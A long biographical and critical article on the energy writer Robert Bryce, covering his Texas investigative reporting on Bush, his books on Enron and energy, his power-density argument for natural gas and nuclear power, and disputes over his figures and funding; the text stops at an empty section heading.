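# Robert Bryce: his career as reporter, energy author, think-tank fellow and Substack writer

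## Texas reporting and the books on Enron and the Bush family

Robert Bryce (born 1960) is a journalist in Austin, Texas, who writes about energy, criticizes wind and solar power, and argues for natural gas and nuclear plants. He came to the subject from local reporting at The Austin Chronicle, a weekly newspaper he wrote for from 1988 to 2001. He then published books on the energy company Enron (2002) and on oil and the Bush family (2004). According to his website, he was managing editor of Energy Tribune, an online publication in Houston, from 2006 to 2010; a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, from 2010 to 2019; and a visiting fellow at the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity from April 2020 to September 2021. He published four more books, all on energy, in 2008, 2010, 2014 and 2020. He has also made documentaries and a podcast, and he now writes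 mainly on Substack, the newsletter platform.

Bryce worked at The Austin Chronicle for twelve years according to his website, and thirteen according to the paper's farewell note in *Naked City*, which counts from his profile of the choreographer Yoshiko Chuma on February 12, 1988. King (2002), in *Enron's Masters of the Universe*, gives the years as 1988 to 2001, most of them as a staff writer on politics. Bryce began as a dance and theater critic and was writing about the environment within a year. He did most of the paper's reporting on the fight to protect water quality in Austin's Barton Creek watershed. He also covered the developer FM Properties and the mining company Freeport-McMoRan, including Freeport's gold mine in Indonesia. He spent much of his early career reporting on environmental issues, though he would later quarrel with environmental groups. Type Investigations' *Robert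 Bryce* dates his writing on the energy business to 1989.

He freelanced throughout. In November 1993 he covered George W. Bush's entry into the race for governor of Texas for the Christian Science Monitor, and he wrote about Bush's finances for the Houston Press and The Texas Observer, a political magazine in Austin. According to Hachette Australia's *Robert Bryce*, a publisher's biography from shortly before the 2004 book, he had written more than 800 articles and had recently worked as a senior writer at the trade magazine Interactive Week.

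### The Rangers and the ballpark

In March 1989, Bush helped assemble the group that bought the Texas Rangers baseball team for $89 million. He invested about $600,000 and received 1.8 percent of the club and a post as one of its two managing general partners, which paid $200,000 a year. In the May 9 issue of The Texas Observer, Bryce (1997) explained how such a small stake could make Bush rich.

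The owners wanted a new stadium and had begun talking to other cities. In October 1990 the mayor of Arlington, where the team played, agreed to a deal that included a half-cent rise in the local sales tax. Voters approved the tax by almost two to one in January 1991. It would supply $135 million of the stadium's $191 million cost. After twelve years the team could take ownership of the stadium for $60 million, which its rent and upkeep payments would already have covered. As Bryce reported in The Texas Observer, the team also kept the revenue from concessions, parking, signs and naming rights, and the right to develop the surrounding 270 acres.

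Nearly thirteen acres of that land were held in trust for the heirs of Curtis Mathes, a television magnate. In April 1991 the legislature passed a bill creating the Arlington Sports Facilities Development Authority and giving it the power of eminent domain, which lets a government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. The authority's appraiser had valued the Mathes tracts at $1.515 million, and the family had asked for $2.835 million. The authority offered $817,220 and took the land when the family refused. In May 1996 a jury awarded the heirs $4.98 million, about six times the offer.

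Bryce's best evidence came from that lawsuit. On October 26, 1990, Mike Reilly, a real estate broker who owned part of the team, advised the club's Tom Schieffer in a memo that if the Mathes family turned down a first offer, "we will probably have to initiate condemnation proceedings after the bond election passes." The vote was still three months away, and the authority that would condemn the property did not yet exist.

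The sums depended on a clause in Bush's contract that would raise his share from under 2 percent to more than 11 percent once his partners had recovered their investment. Bryce multiplied 11 percent by the $138 million at which the magazine Financial World valued the team, and got $15.18 million, a 25-fold return. In an updated version for The Austin Chronicle (1997), he used a newer valuation of $174 million and got $19.14 million. Thomas Hicks bought the club for $250 million in January 1998. The Austin Chronicle's *Governor Deadbeat* (1998) reported that Bush would receive between $10 million and $14 million on an initial $605,000. That was below both projections, but Bryce was right about how the clause would work. Without it, a 1.8 percent share would have brought Bush about $4.5 million at that price. More than half of his proceeds therefore came from the clause, and the rest came from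 the rise in the team's value, to which the public stadium contributed heavily.

The Observer told readers in a note accompanying Bryce (1998) that he "broke the story" of the ballpark in the May 1997 issue. The Observer was his publisher, and its claim covers the stadium deal as a whole. The Houston Chronicle had already reported the contract clause on May 8, 1994, and Bryce credited that report.

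Schieffer responded that Reilly did not speak for the Rangers. The mayor called the stadium a public benefit like any other condemnation project. Bush pointed to the referendum, although a local opponent told Bryce that supporters had spent more than $130,000 on it and opponents $3,000. Bryce wrote that the team's management had "conspired" to use eminent domain for private gain. The evidence against Bush personally was thinner. Glenn Sodd, the Mathes family's lawyer, told Bryce that he had found little sign that Bush was directly involved in the decisions to condemn, and Bush said that he had not known the details. But Bush had told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram in October 1990 that "making a land play" was part of the strategy.

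The libertarian magazine Reason later reached a different conclusion, that Bush and his partners had followed the rules and the rules themselves were scandalous. Most of what Bryce found fits that reading. The charge his evidence supports is inconsistency, since Bush had campaigned for governor as a defender of private property and an opponent of big government. The headline of *Governor Deadbeat* claimed more than the article's facts supported. By then the Mathes judgment had grown with interest to $7.5 million, and the city maintained that its contract required the Rangers to pay any costs above $135 million. Schieffer denied that the team owed the debt, and the dispute remained unresolved.

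### The funeral company and the governor's office

Two years later Bryce reported on another case involving public power and private money in Bush's circle. Service Corporation International (SCI), of Houston, was the largest funeral company in the world, and its chief executive, Robert Waltrip, was an old friend of the Bush family. The company saved money by concentrating work such as embalming in a few places, but it passed little of the saving on to its customers. The Austin Chronicle's *Blowing the Whistle* (1999) cited a survey in which SCI's five Austin-area homes charged $725 for embalming, while competitors charged $200 to $400.

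The dispute began in January 1998, according to the timeline in The Austin Chronicle's *A Pattern of Intimidation? or Just Business?* (1999), when a citizen complained to the Texas Funeral Service Commission, the state regulator, about unlicensed embalming facilities at SCI. The commission's staff found discrepancies in the company's records. On March 31 they issued 23 subpoenas for fifteen months of documents, and on April 10, Good Friday, they arrived unannounced at two SCI funeral homes near Dallas. Waltrip sent the commission's chairman a six-page letter complaining of "storm trooper" tactics.

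The Texas Observer's *Burying the Competition* centers on what happened next. About a month after the inspections, Eliza May, the commission's executive director, attended a meeting in the office of Joe Allbaugh, the governor's chief of staff, with Waltrip, his lawyer and John Whitmire, the Democratic state senator who had requested it. May recalled that Whitmire demanded details of her investigation while Waltrip listened. In August, members of the commission backed a fine of $445,000, and on the same day a private investigator working for SCI began calling May's friends. The commissioners fired her in February 1999. She sued the following month, alleging that she was fired for reporting violations of the law. Meanwhile, a lobbyist whom SCI had paid drafted a bill requiring a public board vote before the director could issue subpoenas. The House removed that provision but kept one abolishing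 the agency's general counsel.

Alongside these events, Bryce reported from campaign records that SCI's political action committee had given Bush $35,000 since 1996 and Whitmire $5,000, more than it gave any other state senator. He also included denials in *Buried in Scandal* (1999). Whitmire said he had only tried to mediate, and Bush's spokesperson Karen Hughes said the governor's staff often met both sides of a controversy. Bryce was not a disinterested party. He disclosed in the article that SCI had threatened in 1996 to sue him and Texas Monthly over an earlier piece about the company, though no suit followed.

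In July, Salon (1999) brought the story to a national audience and suggested that Bush himself had "possibly" attended the meeting. Bush swore in an affidavit that he had not discussed the investigation with SCI's representatives, which May's lawyers disputed. As Bryce reported in *Burying the Past* (1999), a judge ruled at the end of August that Bush need not testify, because May had not proved that he had "unique and superior knowledge" of the facts. Five commissioners stated in affidavits that they had dismissed May because they had lost confidence in her management, and denied a political motive. Bush called the suit frivolous. Both sides had reason to suspect politics, since May was a former treasurer of the Texas Democratic Party and Bush was running for president. May's lawyers added Bush as a defendant in April 2000, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Naked City* (2000).

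In his 1999 articles, Bryce wrote incorrectly that the commission had voted to fine SCI. The Austin Chronicle reported in a follow-up early in 2000 that a panel of three commissioners had recommended the $445,000 fine, for 241 alleged violations, but the full commission had never voted on it. Without that vote, the agency could not impose the penalty. Some observers blamed the two SCI employees who then sat on the board.

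No court decided whether political pressure led to May's dismissal. The Austin Chronicle's *Final Disposition* (2004) reported that the state and SCI had settled her suit in 2001 for more than $200,000, and that the commission had agreed in January 2004 to penalties of about $21,000, under 5 percent of the recommended fine. Bryce (2004) reported in *SCI, Funeral Board Make Nice* that by October the regulator was supporting the company's position in a customer's lawsuit over undisclosed payments to outside embalmers. The documents and the participants' accounts establish the meeting, the donations and the small penalty. The claims that the donations bought the meeting, or that the meeting led to the dismissal, are inferences from the order of events.

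### *Pipe Dreams* and *Cronies*

Enron had grown from a pipeline company into a huge trader of gas and electricity before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Bryce had been following its decline for a year, and that month Publishers Weekly's *Quick Take on Enron Saga* (2001) reported that the publisher PublicAffairs had signed him to write its history. In well under a year, Bryce interviewed more than two hundred people and drew on more than 1,800 printed sources for the book. *Pipe Dreams: Greed, Ego, and the Death of Enron* appeared in October 2002 with an introduction by Molly Ivins, a Texas political columnist.

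Bryce argues in the book that Enron's leaders ruined a sound business. In the interview with King, he said that the "key event" of the company's last years was the departure of its president, Rich Kinder, in late 1996, and that the chairman, Kenneth Lay, had in effect forced Kinder out. Jeff Skilling took over Kinder's role and put deals and trading ahead of pipelines and power plants.

Enron's accounting made the change dangerous. Under mark-to-market accounting, a company values a contract at its estimated current worth and books the gain at once. If Enron signed a twenty-year supply contract and forecast a profit of $5 million a year, it could report most of the discounted value of that $100 million on signing, before the customer had paid for any gas. Where no market price existed for distant years, Enron's own staff supplied the forecast. Reported profits could far exceed the cash Enron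 received, and each year's growth required more new deals than the last. Enron also hid debts and losses in shell companies. Bryce also wrote that few outsiders objected because the analysts' employers wanted Enron's investment banking business and some directors had their own companies that did business with Enron.

Reviewers liked the clarity of *Pipe Dreams*. Publishers Weekly welcomed an Enron book that "actually explains what happened", and Kirkus Reviews praised Bryce's account of the deceptive bookkeeping and the failed ventures in water and broadband. Kirkus also noted how often he brought in executives' sexual affairs, which he treated as part of the company's anything-goes culture. That is the weaker part of his explanation, since plenty of firms with badly behaved executives stay solvent. Dating the turn to 1996 is also a problem. Kinder's departure may have removed a restraint,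 but Enron had already adopted mark-to-market accounting for its gas trading in the early 1990s, while he was still president.

*Cronies: Oil, the Bushes, and the Rise of Texas, America's Superstate* followed from the same publisher in June 2004, five months before Bush's reelection. Bryce widened his subject from a single company to a whole state, arguing that oil and personal ties had carried Texans, above all the Bush family, to national power. The theme had run through his reporting on the ballpark, the funeral company and Enron, but it is much harder to prove for a state over several decades. A reporter can show who gave money to whom and who later got a meeting, but even the SCI case, with its subpoenas, sworn statements and lawsuit, ended without proof that one led to the other.

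### From Texas politics to energy

Writing about Enron and oil moved Bryce from covering state politics to covering the energy business, and by 2006 he was editing Energy Tribune. He still wrote for his old paper, The Austin Chronicle, but on different subjects. In December 2007 it ran his article on the conflict between cutting carbon dioxide emissions and meeting the world's growing demand for energy. Most of his later work is about that conflict, and he relies largely on numbers to make his case.

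Energy is a quantity, such as the heat in a tank of fuel. Power is the rate at which a machine produces or uses energy. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts of power, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. An exajoule (EJ) is a billion billion joules of energy, a unit suited to whole countries. A one-gigawatt plant running nonstop for a year produces about 0.03 EJ. The world used roughly 600 EJ in 2024, an average rate of some 19,000 GW. "Hydrocarbons" is Bryce's usual word for coal, oil and natural gas. A power plant is "dispatchable" if its operators can turn it up or down as needed, as with a gas turbine. Wind and solar farms can cut their output on command, but they cannot raise it beyond what the weather allows.

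## The energy books and the case for gas and nuclear power

In March 2008, PublicAffairs published Bryce's third book, *Gusher of Lies: The Dangerous Delusions of Energy Independence*. The United States then imported about 60 percent of its oil, and politicians of both parties were promising to end that dependence. Bryce argued that a country that used so much energy could not become independent and had little to gain from trying. Because oil trades on a world market, he considered interdependence more realistic. He wanted more domestic drilling as well as continued imports. He was especially scornful of corn ethanol, which he thought cost far more than it was worth.

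William Grimes complained in The New York Times that Bryce's "slashing, ad hominem style of attack" hurt his credibility when he strayed from economics and technology into politics. Richard Whittaker, in The Austin Chronicle, thought the case against energy independence was solid but objected to Bryce's argument tying energy use to wealth and wealth to low child mortality, since the United States uses a great deal of energy yet has one of the worst infant death rates in the industrialized world.

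In *Power Hungry* (2010), Bryce moved his argument from trade to physics. In *The Iron Law Of Power Density, Revisited*, he credits the change to the work of Vaclav Smil, a Canadian geographer who writes about energy, and to a 2007 essay by the environmental scientist Jesse Ausubel, which opened with the claim "Renewables are not green". Bryce judged energy sources by their density, cost and scale, listed thirteen "myths" about green energy, and proposed N2N, meaning natural gas now and nuclear power later. Trevor Butterworth praised the book in The Wall Street Journal as a "brutal, brilliant exploration". Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who later helped Bryce with some calculations, found it well argued but sprawling, and in places "more pastiche than systematic argument".

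Bryce extended the case in his next two books. In *Smaller Faster Lighter Denser Cheaper* (2014), he argued that engineers keep getting more out of less material and space, as with engines and motors, and that this has repeatedly proved predictions of scarcity wrong. *A Question of Power* (2020), a companion to his documentary *Juice*, is about electricity alone. He treats access to electricity as the main difference between rich and poor countries, and calculates that more than three billion people live in places where the average person uses less of it than Bryce's own refrigerator.

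### The argument from density

Bryce's argument begins with demand. In the 2007 column, he pointed out that 1.6 billion people had no electricity at home and that 2.5 billion cooked with wood, dung or other biomass, whose smoke killed about 1.3 million people a year. These people would need far more energy, and he thought rich countries had no standing to tell them otherwise. He did not expect efficiency to offset the growth. He cited the Jevons paradox, named for the British economist who argued in 1865 that using a fuel more economically leads people to burn more of it. He noted that since 1950 the United States had doubled the economic output it got from each unit of energy, yet its energy use had tripled. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because population and incomes also grew and would have raised energy use anyway. But demand did grow as he expected, with world energy use rising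 by 101 EJ between 2010 and 2024.

Bryce next argues from scale. Hydrocarbons supplied about 85 percent of the world's energy in 2007, so a replacement would have to be enormous, and Smil had warned that such transitions take generations. Bryce uses two kinds of density to judge which sources could grow that large.

Energy density is the amount of energy a fuel or battery holds per unit of weight or volume. In *Natural Gas & The Future Of North American Energy*, a slide presentation to the contractor Centuri on June 2, Bryce (2026) put gasoline at 13,000 watt-hours per kilogram and a Tesla lithium-ion battery at 300, a ratio of 43 to 1. Energy density matters most for vehicles, which have to carry their own energy.

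Power density, as he mostly uses the term, is the power obtained from a given area of land, in watts per square meter. He gave his main figures in an August 2023 article, abridged in Climate Change Dispatch's *Climate Beliefs Can't Change The Power Of Power Density* (2023). Dividing one gigawatt by each figure gives the land needed for a steady gigawatt:

| Source | Watts per square meter | Land for a steady gigawatt |
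|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 2,000 | 0.5 square kilometers |
| Solar | 10 | 100 square kilometers |
| Wind | 1 | 1,000 square kilometers |
| Corn ethanol | 0.1 | 10,000 square kilometers |

His claim that nuclear power needs 2,000 times less land than wind and 200 times less than solar follows from the first three rows.

He then moves from land to materials, with what he calls the Iron Law of Power Density: the "lower the power density, the greater the resource intensity". A machine that collects energy from a thin flow has to be big. He takes his numbers from a 2021 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Offshore wind needs about 15,400 kilograms of minerals such as copper and zinc per megawatt of capacity, compared with 2,479 for coal and 1,148 for gas. Wind and solar plants also run well below full capacity much of the time. After Pielke adjusted for that,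 solar and offshore wind each needed about 27 times as much of these minerals as gas per unit of electricity, and onshore wind about 19 times as much.

Bryce also compares energy sources by how much energy they return for each unit used to build and run them. He gives ratios of 100 to 1 for nuclear power and 3.5 to 1 for wind and solar. These figures come from Goehring & Rozencwajg, an investment firm that relied partly on its proprietary research. Such ratios depend heavily on what the analyst counts, for example whether the energy used for wind includes storage, and many published estimates for wind are several times higher.

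Since wind and solar are also intermittent, Bryce concludes that they cannot run a modern society and recommends N2N, or natural gas to nuclear. He favors gas because it is cheap, abundant and dispatchable, and already has a large network of pipelines and storage. He favors nuclear because its plants need little land, steady the grid and protect buyers from swings in hydrocarbon prices. The obstacles he lists for nuclear are regulators, environmental groups, political risk and fuel. Fuel is a real weakness for a source he recommends partly for energy security, because imports made up 99 percent of the uranium oxide that went into American nuclear fuel in 2023.

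### What the land and material figures leave out

The nuclear figure of 2,000 watts per square meter is for one plant, the closed Indian Point station north of New York City. It excludes uranium mines, enrichment plants and waste storage. Bryce's May 2022 newsletter, *Iron Law of Power Density, three podcasts!, and American Crows*, gives a very different ratio for a planned Rolls-Royce reactor, which he calculated would need 10,000 times less land than wind and 1,000 times less than solar.

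A larger problem is that the wind figure counts the whole area of a wind farm, including the fields between the turbines, where farmers still plant crops and graze cattle. The towers, roads and substations usually take up a few percent of the site at most. If they take up 2 percent, the gap between wind and nuclear power falls from a factor of 2,000 to a factor of 40. Solar panels do cover most of their site, but some sit on buildings, including the 3,200 watts of panels that Bryce had on his own roof in 2007. Slow Boring's *The case for clean energy abundance* acknowledges the land tradeoffs and cites a Nature Conservancy study which found that measures such as putting wind and solar on the same sites could cut the change in land use by 70 percent.

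Bryce's best defense of counting a wind project's full area is that people object to turbines they can see and hear, regardless of what grows beneath them. His Renewable Rejection Database, a list of local rejections and restrictions, had 1,202 entries by June 2026. The full area is a fair guide to how many neighbors a project will have, but it overstates how much land the project takes out of use.

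The density argument is strongest against ethanol. Bryce cites a Bloomberg analysis that found American biofuels take up about 80,000 square miles of cropland, more than the area of Nebraska. But that area also weakens his case against solar. Using his figure of 10 watts per square meter for solar, panels on that much land would average about 2,000 GW, roughly four times the electricity the United States uses. So land alone does not rule out a large solar supply. Storage, transmission lines and local consent are harder problems.

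The material figures leave out fuel, so the "resource intensity" in the Iron Law covers only the equipment. Goehring & Rozencwajg, whom Bryce quotes, list about 860 tons of steel, concrete, carbon fiber and copper for a 1.5-megawatt wind turbine. If the turbine runs at a third of its capacity for 25 years, those materials come to 7 or 8 kilograms per megawatt-hour. An efficient gas plant burns roughly 120 kilograms of gas to generate one megawatt-hour. This does not prove that wind requires less mining, because gas is much easier to extract than copper, kilogram for kilogram.

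Power density also doesn't determine cost on its own. In the 2023 article, Bryce attributed a $2.4 billion quarterly loss at the turbine maker Siemens Energy to the Iron Law, but the Reuters report he quoted attributed it to wrinkled rotor blades and faulty gears. He argued that the company had made its turbines too large and fragile in trying to harvest a diffuse source. That is plausible, but manufacturers can fix defects, unlike a limit set by physics. Dense sources can be expensive too. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than twice their original budget and started about seven years late.

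### Did hydrocarbons outgrow solar and wind in 2024?

In one of the June 2026 slides, titled "Where's That Energy Transition?", Bryce used the *Statistical Review of World Energy*, an annual compilation from the Energy Institute in London, to put world hydrocarbon use in 2024 at 513 EJ and solar and wind together at 17 EJ. By his figures, hydrocarbons grew by 8 EJ that year and solar and wind by 3 EJ, so hydrocarbon use "grew 2.7x faster".

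The 2.7 is the ratio of two absolute increases, 8 EJ for hydrocarbons and 3 EJ for solar and wind. "Faster" usually refers to a percentage rate, and by that measure solar and wind grew faster. They rose about 21 percent on these rounded numbers, from 14 to 17 EJ, while hydrocarbons rose 1.6 percent, from 505 to 513 EJ. If solar and wind kept up that pace, their yearly increase would pass 8 EJ in about five years, although percentage growth tends to slow as the base gets larger.

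The result also depends on how the Review counts energy. Seventeen exajoules equals about 4,700 terawatt-hours, roughly what the world's wind and solar farms generated in 2024, so the Review counts only the electricity they deliver. For coal, oil and gas, it counts all the heat in the fuel, though a typical power plant loses more than half of that heat and a car engine loses even more. It also counts the heat from nuclear plants, which is about three times their electrical output. Bryce's slides therefore show nuclear at 31 EJ, nearly twice solar and wind combined, even though nuclear plants generated much less electricity.

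Until its 2025 edition, the Review used a substitution method, which converted wind and solar output to the fuel a conventional plant would have burned to produce the same electricity. For a plant that turns 40 percent of its heat into power, the multiplier is 2.5, so the 3 EJ increase becomes 7.5 EJ, almost as much as the increase in hydrocarbons. The choice of method matters even more for another slide, which shows gas growing more than twice as fast as solar and wind between 2010 and 2024, by 34.9 EJ against 15.4 EJ. With the same multiplier, solar and wind added about 38 EJ, more than gas. Compared with the best gas turbines, which are 60 percent efficient, they added about 26 EJ, less than gas.

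Bryce's absolute figures are the right measure of whether the world is burning less coal, oil and gas. It is not, and 8 EJ of extra hydrocarbons means higher emissions however fast other energy sources grow. Percentage growth is a better measure of whether wind and solar are on course to catch up, and the substitution method shows how much fuel they already replace. Bryce insists that people want the work energy does, not energy itself, and by that standard it makes little sense to count waste heat as supply.

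In 2007 Bryce wrote that without a breakthrough in storage, intermittency would keep wind and solar from providing "much more than single-digit percentages" of the world's electricity. By 2024 they provided about 15 percent, according to the same data. Batteries had become much cheaper by then, but most of the growth came before grids had much storage.

### Energy independence after the shale boom

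When Bryce called energy independence a delusion, drillers were only beginning to extract oil and gas from shale on a large scale. American oil and gas production rose by 38.5 EJ between 2010 and 2024, and the country now exports more crude oil and refined products combined than it imports. Anyone who read *Gusher of Lies* as a forecast that imports would stay near 60 percent would have been badly wrong. The change in natural gas was just as great. Bryce quoted Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the United States the world's largest net exporter of it in *Surging LNG Exports Show US is a Global Natural Gas Superpower*.

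But Bryce's thesis was about markets rather than net exports, and he was right to describe oil in terms of interdependence. The United States still buys a great deal of foreign crude, partly because many of its refineries are built for heavier grades than its shale wells produce. no01's *America's energy independence* cites U.S. Energy Information Administration figures showing that the country imported 6.2 million barrels of crude a day in 2025 and exported 4.0 million. American gasoline prices also depend on events abroad. Umair Irfan reported that after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, gasoline rose to an average of $3.25 a gallon, the sharpest jump since Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

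Gas is different. Bryce's slides show that between February 25 and May 20, 2026, the benchmark gas price rose 74 percent in Europe and 85 percent in Asia but only 9 percent in the United States. Exporters must liquefy gas to ship it overseas, and their capacity to do so is limited, so a shortage abroad cannot quickly drain the American market. The United States has come closer to independence in gas than Bryce thought possible in 2008.

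### Electric cars

Bryce was blunter about electric cars. His July 2010 column *The Electric Car Boondoggle* collected a century of newspaper stories announcing their success, starting with The New York Times in 1911. He predicted that they would hold only "a tiny fraction" of the car market for years and probably decades. He ended, "All-electric cars are the Next Big Thing. And they always will be." The joke also appears in *Power Hungry*, and others took it up. RealClearMarkets' *The Failed Chevy Volt That Won't Go Away* (2011) used it against General Motors' new plug-in car. In December 2011 Bryce argued against electric cars again in National Review, citing weak batteries, safety concerns and poor sales.

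The sales were small. Americans bought 17,345 Nissan Leafs and Chevrolet Volts that year, according to RMI, a clean-energy research group. His technical objection was also sound. He calculated that gasoline held 80 times as much energy per kilogram as the best lithium-ion batteries, or 20 times as much after allowing for the greater efficiency of electric motors. The American Physical Society reported a wider gap, about 100 to 1, for the Volt's battery pack.

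He underestimated how much batteries would improve. His own ratio fell from 80 in 2010 to 43 in 2026, or from 20 to about 11 after the same allowance for motors. That improvement was enough for electric cars to sell in large numbers. They made up 25 percent of new cars sold worldwide in 2025, more than 20 million vehicles, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). The share was almost 55 percent in China and about 97 percent in Norway. The IEA expected a worldwide share of 29 percent for 2026 in its later report *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026).

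Bryce's prediction that electric cars would always be the next big thing has failed, but the evidence still supports some of what he wrote. The IEA's totals include plug-in hybrids, and all-electric cars were only about 16 percent of new car sales in 2025. Both kinds together were still about 5 percent of the cars on the road. In the United States, they made up just under 10 percent of sales. After federal tax credits ended in September 2025, fourth-quarter sales there fell 45 percent from a year earlier, which fits his view that subsidies were holding up the market. His more cautious claim in 2019, that taking carbon out of transportation would take decades, may well prove correct.

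### What he has said about climate science

Bryce opened the 2007 column by writing, "On the science of global climate change, I'm an agnostic." He had seen Al Gore's film, read reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and listened to the skeptics, and he did not know who was right. He added that he no longer cared much, because the practical question was what anyone could do about emissions. He argued that people would have to adapt to a warmer planet "regardless of the cause". Two days later a reader called him an intellectual lightweight, a stooge for oil and coal, or both, in a letter the paper ran as *Bryce a Stooge for Oil and Coal?* (2007). The reader pointed to Angola, which earned $30 billion a year from oil while its average worker lived on $2 a day. The example is a fair warning about who profits from producing hydrocarbons, but it does not rebut Bryce's point about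 consuming energy, because Angola was selling its oil abroad.

By October 2011 Bryce had gone from professing ignorance about climate science to disputing it. He wrote in *Five Truths About Climate Change*, a Wall Street Journal column, that "The science is not settled, not by a long shot." He cited an announcement the previous month that neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector in Italy appeared to have traveled slightly faster than light. Bryce argued that if serious scientists could question Einstein, there had to be room for debate about the atmosphere.

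Scientists in both fields rejected the analogy. In Live Science's *What Do Neutrinos Have to Do With Climate?*, the CERN physicist Jonas Strandberg called the point irrelevant, because whether relativity is correct has no bearing on whether climate research is. Michael Mann, a climate scientist then at Penn State, compared it to rejecting gravity after the discovery of a new animal species. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M said that all science might someday be overturned, so by Bryce's logic no one could act on any of it. Kevin Trenberth, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, said scientists had settled that the climate was changing and that humans were the main cause, but were still working out how much, where and when. In 2012 the neutrino team traced its result to faulty equipment, including a loose cable.

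The column's other arguments did not depend on neutrinos. Global carbon dioxide emissions had risen 28.5 percent during a decade of climate diplomacy, while American emissions had fallen slightly as cheap shale gas displaced coal. Both points support N2N. Bryce then cited a study by the climate scientist Tom Wigley that found switching from coal to gas would do little for the climate in the near term, partly because coal smoke cools the planet by blocking sunlight. Bryce used the study to argue that wind and solar would not help much either, and he acknowledged that, by the same reasoning, neither would his own preferred sources.

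His later remarks mostly concern policy. DeSmog, a website that tracks opponents of climate action, quotes him in 2010 calling gas and nuclear power the best "no regrets" policy, one worth following whether or not warming proves dangerous. In December 2014 he wrote in The Hill that "we should be cheering the news that coal use is rising", because it meant more people were escaping poverty. That follows from his argument about demand but conflicts with N2N, since coal emits about twice as much carbon dioxide as gas for the same electricity. By 2022 he was recommending nuclear power as the only way to produce electricity at scale while protecting nature and cutting greenhouse gases. In his 2023 article on the Iron Law, which he reposted in 2026, he presents N2N as the way forward "if we are serious about cutting emissions", and as a way to save land, whales and eagles and reduce mining. He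 does not say there how much warming he expects or whether he still considers himself an agnostic.

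## Think tanks, testimony to Congress and the dispute over funding

Bryce was managing editor of Energy Tribune from 2006 to September 2010 and wrote articles for it, including one in February 2009 on fourteen studies critical of corn ethanol. From October 2007 to February 2008 he was also a fellow at the Institute for Energy Research (IER), a free-market group that opposes tax subsidies for renewable energy. The Austin Chronicle ran his column on climate and energy in December 2007, during the fellowship, and *Gusher of Lies* came out the month after it ended. DeSmog cites a 2016 version of his website biography for the fellowship dates, but a later version omits the fellowship.

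In April 2010, the month *Power Hungry* appeared, Bryce became a senior fellow in the Manhattan Institute's energy and environment center. In his farewell column for Energy Tribune that September, he wrote that the new job gave him "a platform" for the themes of his last two books. He stayed at the institute until 2019, writing reports and frequent newspaper columns. He then held a visiting fellowship at the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity in Austin for about a year and a half, beginning in 2020.

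His Manhattan Institute reports covered ethanol, coal demand, nuclear plant closures and renewable energy mandates. In *What Happens to an Economy When Forced to Use Renewable Energy?* (May 2016), he argued that European climate policies had sharply raised electricity costs for households and businesses, and that American governments should do a rigorous cost-benefit analysis before imposing similar mandates. Europe's experience is relevant, but rising prices alone do not show how much the policies added, because European bills also include other taxes and the cost of imported fuel. In December 2016 he advised the incoming Trump administration to expand nuclear power, repeal the federal rule requiring biofuels in gasoline, and end the tax credit for electric cars.

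### Who founded the Institute for Energy Research

Critics often tie Bryce to Charles Koch, the billionaire head of the refining and manufacturing company Koch Industries, through the IER. The Nation's *Charles Koch Personally Founded a Group Protecting Oil Industry Handouts*, by the reporter Lee Fang, describes Koch as the IER's founder. KochDocs' *1989 Institute for Humane Studies of Texas Application for Reinstatement* instead names Koch and Robert Bradley Jr., the IER's chief executive, as co-founders.

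Both accounts rest on Texas filings for an earlier nonprofit, the Institute for Humane Studies of Texas. HuffPost's *Charles Koch Linked To Creation Of Fossil Fuel-Defending Nonprofit* reported that the 1984 articles of incorporation list Bradley, his father and Walter Grinder as the three incorporators and Koch as a board member. In *The Institute for Energy Research* (2021), Bradley calls Koch a "passive director" who gave no money and had no part in what followed. The Texas group had gone dormant by June 1989, when Bradley renamed it the Institute for Energy Research and formed his own board. He wanted an affiliation separate from his employer, a pipeline company owned by Enron. The new institute's first-year budget was $2,000.

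Bradley therefore founded the IER, using the shell of a nonprofit that had Koch on its first board. One document, an April 2007 filing, fits this account badly because it still listed Koch as a director until someone crossed out the names and attached a new list. The form may have been outdated, since Bradley says the original board dissolved in 1989. The institute's later ties matter more than its origin for judging Bryce's fellowship. HuffPost reported in 2014 that two Koch family foundations had given the institute money and that its president, Thomas Pyle, was a former Koch Industries lobbyist.

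### "The Gas Is Greener"

The dispute over Bryce's disclosures began with *The Gas Is Greener*, his column in The New York Times on June 7, 2011. California had just required its utilities to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2020, and Bryce set out to calculate how much land and steel that would take.

He took a third of the state's peak demand of 52,000 megawatts, or about 17,000 megawatts, and split it evenly between solar and wind. The Ivanpah solar plant, then under construction in the Mojave Desert, would produce up to 370 megawatts on 3,600 acres. At that rate, 8,500 megawatts of solar would cover about 129 square miles. The Roscoe wind farm in Texas had 781.5 megawatts on 154 square miles, so the wind half would need more than 70 times the area of Manhattan. He also estimated that wind turbines take 50 tons of steel per megawatt and gas turbines less than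 a quarter of a ton.

According to a rebuttal that ran in National Geographic and on RMI's website, the mandate applied to annual consumption, not peak demand, and California already got 18 percent of its electricity from renewable sources. By its calculation, Bryce had overestimated the new construction by more than 400 percent.

Both objections to his method are correct, but his total was about right. California used roughly 270 terawatt-hours a year, so the missing 15 percent was about 40 terawatt-hours, or an average of 4,600 megawatts. Supplying that would take about 16,500 megawatts of wind and solar plants running at 28 percent of capacity. Bryce had also ignored how far below capacity such plants run, and that error roughly canceled the other two.

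The steel comparison is worse. Bryce wrote that the gap was "several" orders of magnitude, but his own figures put it at a factor of about 240, a little over two. He counted the whole wind turbine but only the gas plant's 9-ton engine, leaving out the generator, building, wells and pipelines. The New Republic's *Hot Air*, by a researcher at the Brookings Institution, called his claim unfounded and noted that the case against wind and solar came down to land and steel. Bryce's column also gives no figures for gas plants' emissions or the effects of drilling, which readers would need to judge whether gas is greener.

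### The petition and the public editor's reply

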